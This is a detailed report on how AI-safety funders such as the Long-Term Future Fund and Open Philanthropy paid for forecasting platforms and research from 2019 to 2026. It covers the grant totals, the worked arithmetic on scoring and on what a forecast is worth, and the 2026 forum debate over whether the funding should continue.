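# Funding forecasters and forecasting platforms as AI safety work

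## What was funded, by whom and for how much

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events when there is too little data to rely on a statistical model alone. Since 2019, funders concerned about risks from advanced artificial intelligence have paid for it as part of their AI safety work, supporting individual researchers, websites that collect forecasts and studies of how people can forecast better. Most of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and Open Philanthropy. The LTFF was a grant fund that part-time managers ran from 2017 to 2026. It was part of EA Funds, a donation service of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find where money and effort do the most good. Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder, took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

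### Platforms, scores and superforecasters

A forecasting platform is a website, such as Metaculus, that collects many people's probabilities on defined questions, combines them, and scores the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Each question needs a closing date and a rule for deciding the answer. Prediction markets such as Manifold and Polymarket are similar, but people trade contracts whose prices serve as the probabilities.

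Forecasts are commonly scored with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some AI model will be released by June, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it is released and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% can expect 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, but saying 90% raises that to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". Luck affects any single score, so forecasters build a reputation over many questions. Those with the best records are called superforecasters, a term from psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments.

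In *Forecasting*, the page describing its programme, Open Philanthropy complained that officials and managers make decisions affecting millions of people on vague hunches, leaving no record that would show whom to trust. Funders could see a remedy in Tetlock's finding that choosing good forecasters, training them and pooling their answers makes forecasts more accurate. Forecasts about advanced AI have to rely mostly on judgment, because the technology is new and there is little past data to extrapolate from.

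### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

In spring 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $875,150 to 21 recipients. Its *April 2019* report lists four grants for forecasting, totaling $197,000, or about 23% of the round. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also worked on the discussion site LessWrong, recommended all four. He explained his reasons and worries in detail, so the thinking behind these small grants is easier to follow than that behind most of the large ones that came later.

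Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, asked for $150,000 and got $70,000. The platform had about 10,000 registered users at the time, who had made more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions. Aguirre planned to add social features, such as private groups and a way to follow other people's predictions. He also had a more ambitious plan to let users link questions by specifying, for instance, that Y can happen only if X does. The site would combine these links into a network, so that news about one event would change the probabilities of others.

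Ozzie Gooen received $70,000 to hire a software engineer for Foretold, an application in which forecasters entered probability distributions instead of single numbers. He proposed to judge its progress at first by user activity and LessWrong upvotes, with a proper evaluation later.

Jacob Lagerros received $27,000 for food, board, travel and some financial slack. He had dropped out of a master's programme to build a private platform where AI safety and policy researchers could put questions to people with superforecaster-level skill. Habryka did not assess the project in detail because the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had already looked into it.

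Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left the research group AI Impacts, received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka had read only a little of her work and wrote that it was not why he recommended the grant. He wanted a known and trusted researcher to have enough to live on while she found the right job. The grant supported her career as much as it funded forecasting, so 23% is a generous count.

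In supporting all three software projects, Habryka argued that people trying to improve the long-term future are confused about which problems need solving and even about what would count as progress. They therefore need tools that let many people work on a problem together and record what they have found, and he saw forecasting platforms as such tools. As evidence of promise, he cited the economist Robin Hanson's work on prediction markets and Tetlock's finding that a simple platform could outperform the CIA. Tetlock's finding is shakier than it looked in 2019. A commenter in the forum thread *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* (2024) pointed to a review by the research group Arb, which the commenter thought debunked the claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts.

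Habryka worried most that nobody would use the products. PredictionBook, an earlier site, had struggled to find users. Guesstimate, Gooen's own spreadsheet in which every cell holds a probability distribution, had struggled too, although Habryka thought it very well made. He expected many platforms to fail before a good one emerged and warned against reading too much into each failure, since the Good Judgment Project, which grew out of Tetlock's research, did attract steady users. Metaculus also had nobody working on it full time. Habryka expected it to struggle without a dedicated champion, particularly against the better-resourced Good Judgment Project, and he gave less than half of what Aguirre had asked for, partly in the hope that Metaculus would hire such a person.

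A year later Habryka was much more enthusiastic. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* report records another $65,000 for Metaculus, to make it useful to effective altruist and other organisations. His reasons were that Metaculus now had a full-time lead, Tamay Besiroglu, that users could enter probability distributions, and that he had been using the site more himself. He also thought the people choosing the questions were much better than their rivals at producing forecasts he cared about. He did not mention any decision that a Metaculus forecast had changed.

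After that, the fund's forecasting grants went mainly to individuals for research, rather than to pay them for answering forecasting questions. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report lists a further $80,401 for McCaslin to continue her projects and $42,000 for Joel Becker to research forecasting and pandemics. An anonymous doctoral student got $41,869 for two more years of a machine learning PhD focused on AI forecasting, to cover things like office equipment and a cleaner that would free up time for research. In *December 2021*, Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported $99,551 for Noemi Dreksler to run surveys on AI governance and forecasting for two years, and $4,800 for Anson Ho to study how quickly AI abilities might take off.

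Metaculus later received much larger grants. Gooen founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019, and with support from the LTFF, Coefficient Giving and others it built Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain estimates. In 2026 he left for an AI safety job at Google DeepMind. He wrote in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he had felt constrained by computing budgets and had grown more concerned that advanced AI might arrive soon. Guesstimate and Squiggle's website will stay online, with enough money for at least four years of upkeep. Foretold, which had not worked for some time, is closing permanently. Habryka's worry about users was fair, since Gooen described the field as a small niche in which a company would probably have had to change direction to find a large market.

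### Open Philanthropy's larger grants

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting projects in 2015. Some of its early payments to platforms were small contracts tied to AI. For example, it paid Metaculus $100,000 for work on forecasting the future of machine learning and filed the contract under risks from advanced AI. The sums grew quickly from 2021. The table lists the main awards, mostly from the records of Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving.

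| Date | Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Hypermind | $121,124 | AI forecasting tournament |
| September 2021 | ARLIS | $7,993,780 | Two forecasting platforms |
| October 2021 | University of Pennsylvania | $275,000 | Planning a tournament |
| May 2022 | Metaculus | $5,500,000 | Platform development |
| December 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | $6,305,675 | Science of forecasting |
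| April 2024 | Metaculus | $2,750,000 | Platform development |
| May 2024 | Sage | $550,000 | Forecasting software |
| August 2024 | RAND Corporation | $3,400,000 | In-house forecasting platform |
| February 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute | $10,080,000 | General support |

ARLIS is an intelligence and security laboratory at the University of Maryland. The grant supported INFER, a public forecasting site. ARLIS's two platforms were to answer questions for policymakers, according to the funder's description as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security — Forecasting Platforms*. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus — Platform Development* also reproduces the funder's explicit AI rationale for the 2022 Metaculus grant, which was to provide better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens.

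The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Tetlock co-founded, received the most money. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* describes the 2022 award as funding for a new platform and for tests of different forecasting techniques. By 2025 the emphasis had moved towards putting forecasts to use. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* adds the aim of making forecasts more relevant to high-stakes policy decisions, along with estimates of existential risk and work on early warning signals. Each award covered three years.

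The RAND money was a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*, he chose to spend it on a platform for professional forecasters and RAND's own staff. The grant to Sage funded tools such as Fatebook, which people use to record and score their own predictions.

The seven awards of half a million dollars or more total $36.6 million, of which platforms received $19.6 million and FRI $16.4 million. Some forecasting grants also continued to come from the AI budget, which affects the totals below. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus Forecasting Tournaments* describes a grant of $532,400 for contests between language models and human forecasters. Its *Forecasting Research Initiative AI Progress Forecasting Panel* describes another of $1,071,000 for a panel of AI experts to forecast harmful capabilities.

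### The dedicated programme and its closure

Before 2024, Open Philanthropy's AI governance team handled its forecasting grants. Tereick (2024) announced in *New Grantmaking Program* that forecasting had become its own focus area, with two full-time staff, Benjamin Tereick and Javier Prieto. They wanted to fund accurate forecasts on questions that could influence decision-makers' choices, and to get decision-makers to use forecasts. Tereick wrote that the team did not yet know which kind of project was most promising and would probably try several. The program covered global health as well as catastrophic risks, so not all of its spending should be counted as AI safety funding.

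The programme's last big initiative was a call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which Coefficient Giving announced in its newsletter in December 2025. The *Request for Proposals* offered $8–10 million in total, with a typical grant of $100,000 to $1 million for six months to two years. Eligible work included AI systems that answer forecasting questions directly, tools that break a vague worry into measurable parts, and tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The team expected AI forecasters to catch up with top superforecasters soon, which would make forecasts much cheaper. It judged that the sums were too modest and the tasks too specific for any general speed-up of AI development to outweigh the benefit.

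Applications closed on February 7, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30.

Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice, but said it would keep making "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. This puts forecasting roughly back where it was before 2024, inside the AI budget. Forecasting proposals will now presumably have to compete with everything else that budget could fund.

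The LTFF closed in the same year because its managers wanted to spend their time on other work and some of the unusual grants they liked best had become legally awkward to make. Forecasting had little to do with the decision. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The forecasting grants described above, from 2019 to 2021, total about $530,000, or 1.5% of that, although counting further support for QURI would raise the share a little.

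EA Funds has replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time team and started with about $1 million. The new fund focuses on technical AI safety and AI governance, and lists forecasting and field-building as supporting areas. Its grants will typically be below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, which is enough to fund another project the size of Foretold. It cannot replace Coefficient Giving as a backer of large institutions, since FRI's last award averages about $3.4 million a year.

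### Why the totals disagree

The highest estimate in circulation comes from Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, whose *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) put effective altruists' spending on forecasting at "near $100M". This included money for FRI, Metaculus, the Good Judgment Project, the Swift Centre, Sage and Squiggle, and both grants to and investments in Manifold, but not the billions raised by the commercial markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Abramovitch said he had taken totals from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets. At least one item was wrong. A member of the Swift Centre, which advises organisations on forecasting, objected that it had never received millions and earned most of its income from clients, and Abramovitch accepted the correction.

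In late 2025 Open Philanthropy's forecasting page listed 31 grants totalling more than $44 million, about half of Abramovitch's $100 million figure. Adding even a reduced set of awards from the last call would bring the total to around $50 million. The page leaves out the LTFF, other donors and the forecasting grants made from the AI budget. The AI-budget grants described here would add less than $2 million, and the LTFF's about half a million. To get near $100 million, most of the difference would have to come from other donors and stakes in companies, and a stake in Manifold is an investment that might pay something back. Abramovitch did not publish an itemised sum. About $50 million is the better-supported figure, though $100 million is possible on a very broad definition.

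The annual figures differ for similar reasons. A commenter on Abramovitch's post put the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. That total counts each award in full in the year the funder made it, and FRI's three-year award accounts for 63% of it. Spreading the FRI award over its three years lowers the total to about $9 million, although including instalments of older awards would raise it somewhat.

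Another participant guessed that perhaps $10 million a year of AI and long-term-future money went into forecasting. The count was meant to be broad, including AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The guess is hard to reconcile with $15.9 million from one fund unless it refers to money spent rather than awarded. A reply put the figure closer to $25 million because many forecasting grants come from elsewhere, including Navigating Transformative AI. Neither person listed the grants behind their estimate. Abramovitch did not expect the fund's closure to bring Coefficient Giving's forecasting grants below $5 million in 2026 or 2027.

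## The case for funding forecasting from AI safety budgets

The case for paying for forecasts out of an AI safety budget is that they will help somebody make better decisions, since knowing when advanced AI will arrive prevents no harm by itself. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines impact as the extent to which forecasts directly affect important decisions. The post allows for other routes to impact, and some defenders of forecasting rely on those.

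### When a forecast is worth paying for

Suppose a funder has to choose between two research programmes. Programme A yields 10 units of benefit if advanced AI comes early and 2 if it comes late. Programme B yields 2 if it comes early and 10 if it comes late. The funder puts the chance of early arrival at 30%. A's expected benefit is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 and B's is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6, so the funder picks B.

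Now suppose the funder can buy a forecast before choosing. The forecast has a one-in-three chance of raising the probability of early arrival to 60% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 15%. At 60% the funder switches to A, which is then worth 6.8. At 15% the funder stays with B, which is then worth 8.8. The average is 6.8 × 1/3 + 8.8 × 2/3, or about 8.13, which is 7% better than choosing without the forecast. If benefits rise in proportion to spending, the funder could spend up to about 6.6% of the budget on the forecast and still do better than without it.

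A forecast that could only move the probability to 25% or 35% would be worth nothing here, however accurate it was. B is the better choice at any probability below 50%, so the funder would pick B either way.

The value of following a forecast also depends on the forecaster's skill. If the forecasts are pure noise and the funder follows them anyway, the funder will switch to A a third of the time, even though A is worth only 4.4, and the average will fall to about 6.5. That loss is twice the gain from a good forecast, so the funder should follow the forecaster only if at least two-thirds sure that the forecasts are informative. Track records are supposed to provide that confidence.

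Ignorance about the future is not enough to make a forecast worth funding. The economist Antony Millner told the American Economic Association that people are bad at forecasting the long run, but that this does not mean they should put effort into getting better at it.

### Putting existing forecasts on the record

The fullest public defence came from Josh Rosenberg, chief executive and co-founder of FRI, in reply to Abramovitch's *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Rosenberg pointed out that people already base major decisions on forecasts about AI. 80,000 Hours uses AI timelines, which are predictions of when advanced AI will arrive, to advise people on what to work on. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2027, and Rosenberg thinks this forecast informs much of the company's work and policy outreach.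 A commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* guessed in 2024 that research on timelines had shifted more altruistic money in the previous few years than any other research.

If so, plenty of people face choices like the one between A and B. But much of this influence comes from essays, scenarios and executives' statements, and little of it clearly comes from the platforms and panels that funders paid for. Rosenberg wants forecasting research to produce beliefs specific enough to hold people to. Coefficient Giving gave a similar reason for its Forecasting Fund, saying that with an explicit number, nobody has to guess whether "probably" means 60% or 90%. Its grantmakers often put probabilities on the outcomes of their grants to test and refine their judgment.

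Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) quotes Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner as saying that corporations and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and little or nothing on checking their accuracy. A funder could pay for that checking, although buyers who have never checked accuracy may not want more accurate forecasts.

Rosenberg also wants to record what rival groups predict before anyone knows who is right. He gave the example of AI's economic effects, to which governments will probably respond by spending many billions of dollars. Economists have the most say in public policy here, but some researchers at Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, think the economists are badly mistaken. Recording each group's forecasts now would let policymakers see later whom to trust.

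An organiser of yearly AI forecasting surveys gave much the same rationale in the LessWrong discussion. In these surveys, hundreds of people predict benchmark scores, revenue and other indicators a year ahead. The aim is to find out whether AI is moving faster than people expected and who predicts well. The organiser said the surveys were not meant to produce predictions directly useful for important decisions, and called running the 2026 edition a borderline choice, even though it took only 18 hours of their own time to set up.

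It is hard to learn whose forecasts about AI are right in time to act on them. One analysis of the survey results found that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. Questions that close within a year may not show which group is right, and by the time longer ones do, many of the decisions they could have informed will have been made. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, cites experiments in which crowds of forecasters beat subject-matter experts, but adds that the tools have so far been confined to narrow, well-defined, short-term problems. Rosenberg was also surprised by how few experts on FRI's panels predicted the transformative effects that leaders of AI companies talk about. He plans to recruit more people who hold that view so that it can be properly tested against the others.

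### Forecasting what a policy would do

The Forecasting Research Institute also offers conditional policy forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone adopts a given policy. A regulator might ask how likely a serious AI-assisted cyberattack is if companies adopt some safeguard, and how likely if they do not. In the example of the two programmes, these forecasts would help estimate the 10s and the 2s, whereas a timelines forecast changes only the 30%. Rosenberg says decision-makers often find conditional forecasts the most helpful.

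He argues, with good reason, that prediction markets supply them badly. A market can take bets that count only if companies adopt the safeguard, but its price will reflect correlation as well as the safeguard's effect. For example, companies may adopt safeguards mainly when attacks already look likely. The market would then show a high risk given adoption, even if the safeguard worked.

Distant events are also a problem for prediction markets. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in ten years trades at 60 cents, and a trader is sure that the true probability is 70%. Buying it earns an expected 17% over the decade, or about 1.6% a year, which is less than a safe bond usually pays. Abramovitch himself made this point about money locked up in long-running markets. Rare events are a problem because a trader who thinks a 1% price is too high has to risk 99 cents to win one cent. Traders also have an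 incentive to keep their reasoning private, although policymakers often need it. FRI instead pays experts and skilled forecasters to answer questions and explain their answers, and a government report can cite the experts.

Even when people are paid to forecast, scoring works least well for the forecasts that Rosenberg considers most useful. Companies either adopt the safeguard or they do not, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. The regulator wants to know the difference between the two, which cannot be tested unless some places adopt the policy and comparable places do not.

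### The cost now and later

Philanthropists and governments are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, and Rosenberg thinks it reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on finding out what is likely to happen. At first sight, the arithmetic supports his view. FRI's latest award, about $3.4 million a year, would pay for itself if it made $1 billion of AI policy spending 0.34% more effective.

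But most of that money will be spent without anyone consulting a forecast. Eva Vivalt, an economist involved with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, suggested estimating how much of an organisation's spending is informed by forecasts and how much they change it. If forecasts inform 1% of the billion, they have to improve that 1% by 34% to cover FRI's cost. Abramovitch distrusts calculations that multiply a small percentage by a large number. Vivalt replied that she meant a share of actual spending, which one could trace through an organisation's workstreams, not a small probability of a huge success.

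Another commenter objected to judging new grants by old ones. If $100 million has produced $10 million of value, and another $10 million would raise the total to $30 million, the new grant returns twice its cost even though the programme is still a failure. The logic is sound, but the figures are invented, and much of a funder's evidence about what a new grant would do comes from the old ones.

Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. A policy researcher could then ask the exact question they need answered, upload confidential documents and get a detailed explanation with every number. AI systems could answer enough questions to make their accuracy easy to test. They could also make, without tiring, the huge numbers of conditional forecasts needed to find out which facts a disagreement depends on. Human forecasters were still ahead of AI in May 2026,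 when *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed 11 analyses by Metaculus. The platform's best forecasters had beaten the bots by a large margin in each of four quarterly tournaments, although the gap was narrowing.

If forecasts will soon be cheap, that could equally be a reason to wait. Abramovitch argued that AI systems able to use forecasts can also make them, so funders don't need to hurry. Rosenberg answers that the next few years are the ones that matter. Informed people disagree widely about what the world will look like in 2030, and nobody can go back later and collect honest predictions from 2026. This is a good argument for surveys and panels, which record current opinions, but a much weaker one for building another platform.

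### Better reasoning as the product

A Founders Pledge grantmaker and superforecaster defended part of the field on different grounds in the Effective Altruism Forum thread on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. The grantmaker saw little point in paying for more precise probabilities, because no important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. Likewise, the funder in the example above had no use for a forecast that could not move the probability past 50%. On this view, donors should fund institutions that reason well enough to produce good forecasts, and the forecasts themselves are a by-product.

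The grantmaker had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. This is probably the International Institute for Strategic Studies programme that appears in Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*. The programme is meant to apply forecasting to strategic risks and embed it within NATO governments. Almost everyone interviewed for the investigation valued the process of making a forecast, which required analysts to find a useful question, break their reasoning into parts and bring disagreements into the open. It also gave them an estimate they could revise as events unfolded and compare with their colleagues'.

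This seems plausible, and it explains how forecasting could help an organisation that never acts on a particular probability. It is also harder to check, because if the forecasts are a by-product, a good Brier score does not show that the institution now makes better decisions. The evidence for it is the opinion of people interviewed about a prospective grant. Vivalt is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would provide better evidence.

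The argument supports grants that place forecasters inside institutions, as the RAND award did, much more than grants for public platforms or for research into small gains in accuracy. The grantmaker thought that effective altruists had been more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, but that too little time had passed to call the work a failure.

### Confidential evidence and paid defenders

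Abramovitch first replied to Rosenberg that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. He thought anyone employed in forecasting should assume they overrate it. Rosenberg had disclosed his position at the start. Founders Pledge has an interest too, since it has made many forecasting grants. Its *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk* records that it also recommended Tetlock's research to donors. Vivalt is not paid for her forecasting work, but she chose it because she thinks it is useful.

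Readers cannot check Rosenberg's claims of influence on AI companies' safety policies and on national security officials, because he says that most of the details are confidential. The conflict of interest therefore matters much more here than it does for arguments about interest rates or scoring, which readers can check for themselves. Abramovitch offered to sign a non-disclosure agreement and asked FRI to estimate the dollar value of each changed decision and how much more likely FRI had made the change.

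Rosenberg accepted that saying a forecast "informed" a policy is not enough. He said FRI shares its case studies mainly with its funders, who assess them, and that it hopes to publish more in time. Coefficient Giving, FRI's largest funder, has presumably seen some of the case studies. Its second award was larger than its first, which suggests it was satisfied with the first, but it has since closed the Forecasting Fund, so outsiders cannot infer much.

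Paying clients would be a more public sign of value. One participant in the forum thread believed that AI companies pay FRI for forecasts to use in safety planning, and thought the companies had every reason to spend the money well. Vivalt argued that philanthropists should pay even if companies do too, because some institutions that would use forecasts have no mandate to spend money on them, and because basic research benefits people who never paid for it.

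### Competing with other AI safety grants

Another critic argued that little remains of Rosenberg's defence without the parts about AI, so forecasting of FRI's kind should count as a branch of AI safety. To deserve funding, it would then have to be a better use of an AI safety budget than the alternatives, which the critic expected to be a much higher bar.

Rosenberg largely agreed. Most of FRI's money has gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting, and he thought it fair to judge FRI on that work. Open Philanthropy had organised its grants similarly, placing its forecasting team in its Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio. Rosenberg proposed that funders treat "AI measurement" as a separate area, alongside technical safety research, AI governance and field-building. It would give people in those other areas evidence on timelines, the size of particular risks and which policies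 work.

He would compare FRI with organisations such as Epoch and Our World in Data, which publish data for anyone to use, or with think tanks such as GovAI, which studies how to govern AI. Their benefits are spread over many readers and are hard to measure. This comparison is fairer than one with a charity that can count the bed nets it has handed out, but it does not establish that FRI is a better use of money than Epoch or GovAI. Abramovitch said he saw no reason to prefer FRI to anything else with diffuse benefits.

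For now FRI sets itself targets for prominent citations, which measure attention better than they measure changed decisions. Rosenberg said he would welcome a more intensive comparison, and that funders should respond to the results. Most attempts to evaluate think tanks and public data projects have disappointed him. He also wrote that forecasting's impact had fallen far short of his long-held hopes, and that he was uncertain whether the research would achieve enough in future.

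## The case for stopping or redirecting the money

Abramovitch published *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong in late April 2026. He argues that forecasting has not been worth the money donors have put in, and he doubts that more money would change that. He doesn't claim that forecasting could never be useful, and he is happy for it to survive as a hobby. He had quit Manifold more than two years earlier but still ranked eighth on it, and he pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

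### A tool in search of a problem

Abramovitch thinks people should start with a problem and then look for whatever solves it. He says supporters of forecasting instead start with forecasting and look for somewhere to use it, much as blockchain enthusiasts do with blockchain. His example of this is the question "How can we leverage forecasting into better decisions?" The *Manifund Essay Prize*, a competition on the charitable funding site Manifund, set entrants that question. The organizers admitted in their announcement that effective altruists did not seem to be making better decisions despite all they had invested.

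Tools do sometimes come before their uses. A commenter in the LessWrong thread pointed out that steam engines and light bulbs went through decades of failure, and that a half-developed technology can save years when a need for it appears. The commenter's modern example was blockchain records for tracing critical minerals, but another participant replied that fraud in that trade usually begins when somebody enters false data, which a blockchain cannot detect. The commenter conceded that the example was a poor choice and said they had never meant the argument to justify funding any particular project.

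Someone else compared forecasting to seat belts and childproof medicine caps, which worked but spread only after a concentrated push. Abramovitch answered that investors should avoid a startup that says it only needs better marketing. He said that chatbots spread with little advertising, and that almost everyone important has heard of Polymarket and Kalshi but doesn't find them useful for decisions. Vaccines and motorcycle helmets show that he is too quick to assume useful things spread by themselves. But forecasts differ from seat belts, because a seat belt protects anyone who wears it and governments could make people wear one, while nobody can make a minister act on a forecast.

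One commenter did describe using prices on nuclear war markets to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. This is a real use, but a small return on tens of millions of dollars. Abramovitch found the example interesting but did not change his mind.

### Enough money and time to show results

Abramovitch estimates that effective altruists have put nearly $100 million and thousands of person-years into forecasting, though his count is disputed. He thinks that much effort should have produced results he can point to. By comparison, malaria nets have saved about 200,000 lives, and campaigns have got hundreds of millions of hens out of cages. He estimates that saving a child's life costs about $5,000 and keeping a hen out of a cage for ten years costs about $1. The forecasting platform Manifold took roughly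 $6 million in investment, which he calculates is $6,000 per daily user.

Several people objected that nobody applies this standard to the rest of AI safety. Most forecasting money comes from donors concerned with AI and the long-term future, who would probably not have spent it on bed nets or hen welfare. At most, the comparison shows that these donors' giving in general is less cost-effective than global health, and Abramovitch would then have to argue about how much future generations matter. Another commenter noticed that Abramovitch's list of successes contained no advance in technical AI safety. It did include AI legislation that had passed or nearly passed, which is a fairer comparison, but he did not say what that legislation had cost donors or how much credit they deserved.

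Others thought he was judging too soon. *Forecasting is Not Overrated and It's Probably Funded Appropriately*, a reply posted on LessWrong a couple of days later, agreed that tens of millions more would probably bring a poor return. But it argued that the early money for Metaculus and Manifold had brought a very good return, and that the field was still in its first generation of researchers.

FRI has existed for a little over three years and can fairly argue that it is too young to judge, but prediction markets have had much longer. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026), an article by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, traces the idea of judging policies by markets to a 2000 proposal by Robin Hanson. Google had an internal market by 2005. Abramovitch asked Rosenberg when, if ever, it would be reasonable to give up, and anyone who says it is too early to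 judge ought to have an answer.

Hits-based giving means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to make up for the failures. Abramovitch accepts this as a reason for the first grants, but says that funders who use it must look for the hits and stop if none appear.

How soon a funder should stop depends on how confident it was at the start. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $5 million each. If the field is promising, each grant has a 5% chance of producing $200 million of benefit, so it is worth $10 million on average. If the field is not promising, no grant produces anything. All 20 grants would fail 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) even in a promising field. A funder who began 60% sure that the field was promising should therefore be only 35% sure after 20 failures. The next grant would be worth $3.5 million on average, less than it costs, so this funder should stop. A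 funder who began 80% sure would still be 59% sure, and the next grant would be worth $5.9 million, so that funder should continue. Both were right to begin, and they can reasonably disagree about stopping.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a hit. Some defenders count people who were noticed through their forecasting. Joel Becker, for example, received an LTFF grant in 2021, was once Manifold's top trader, and later joined METR. Abramovitch suspects that such people would have done well anyway. He first estimated that fewer than 25 previously unknown people owe their roles to forecasting, then said that 5 to 10 was fairer. A lawyer replied that without a strong Metaculus record they could not have got involved with Epoch and co-written a report there on how fast robot production could grow. A few cases like that would matter a lot to a small field, but a tournament with modest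 prizes could probably find such people for far less money.

### Culture and play

If forecasting has achieved so little, something else must explain why donors kept funding it. Abramovitch's theory is that forecasting became part of the culture of effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), like living in group houses. He contrasts it with customs such as giving away 10% of one's income, which people adopt because they expect them to do good.

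He also thinks forecasting is mostly a game that feels productive. He plays board games too, but doesn't pretend that they help the world. A forecaster who moves a market on AI from 57% to 53% enjoys being right when others are wrong, and can believe that the trade helped society reason a little better.

There is some truth in this. A Swift Centre forecaster in the thread tries to forecast only when paid, because it can be a distraction, but also finds that it sharpens the mind. Abramovitch says he reasoned no better when he stopped forecasting than when he started. Another commenter said that prediction markets had visibly changed two of the three offices they had worked in and affected which projects people there chose.

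The theory doesn't fully explain the funding, though. Most of the money came from a few grantmakers at one institution, and Coefficient Giving had announced the closure of its Forecasting Fund two months before the post appeared. People can also enjoy something that is useful, so Abramovitch needs other evidence for the failure that the theory is meant to explain.

Entertaining questions could even help by attracting forecasters who later turn to serious ones. The Asterisk article's author filled Google's current internal market with entertaining questions for that reason. But this effect has not yet appeared on the big commercial sites. Sports account for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket in the markets the author judged potentially useful peaked at $534 million around the 2024 US election and has since fallen to about $466 million.

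### Why long-range questions get few good forecasts

The questions that matter most for AI safety are among the hardest to run a market on. *Mantic Monday*, a January 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives examples such as whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling chips to China will help it win the AI race. Unlike sports bets, such questions can take many years to settle, depend on a policy that nobody may adopt, or have no clear test for the answer.

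Long waits make market prices especially unreliable, because few traders will lock up money for ten years when a bond would pay more. Suppose a trader thinks an event is 70% likely and can earn 4% a year on a bond. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if the event happens is worth only 47 cents to the trader today (0.70 ÷ 1.04¹⁰), and the opposite contract is worth 20 cents. The trader will therefore buy the first contract only below 47 cents, and the second only when the first costs more than 80 cents. Between those prices, the trader has no reason to correct the market even if it is badly wrong. For a question that settles in one year, the range is only 67 to 71 cents. A site that paid interest on deposits could narrow the gap.

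No interest rate would help with the worst outcomes, because someone who correctly bets on human extinction will never collect. Traders therefore have good reason to bet against it. A commenter made the same point about the nuclear war markets behind the Lighthaven evacuation plan. Prices in those markets probably understate the danger.

Thin trading then makes the prices less reliable. The Asterisk article examined 6,797 potentially useful markets and found that those with more trading were more accurate, but only among markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a lack of traders reduces accuracy most on longer questions. The few dozen markets on AI had attracted a total of $25 million. Some were bets on which company would have the best model that week, as decided by a public vote on a website. The article judged these markets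 not good enough to help a firm choose a supplier or an official choose a regulation.

Platforms where people don't bet money tie up no capital, but they struggle too. One Metaculus user wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread that the questions they had posted drew so few forecasts that the results tended not to change their mind.

### Where critics would send the money

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who helped write AI 2027, agreed with much of Abramovitch's complaint about forecasts that combine probabilities from many people who each spend a little time on a well-defined question. In the LessWrong thread, he said he was much more excited about scenarios and about Open Philanthropy's long investigations into questions such as when advanced AI will arrive. He thinks these are valuable mainly because they offer new ways of understanding a problem, and he changed his own work accordingly.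 He still expects aggregated forecasts to become more useful as advanced AI gets closer, because forecasters will have better trends to extrapolate and more questions they can define precisely.

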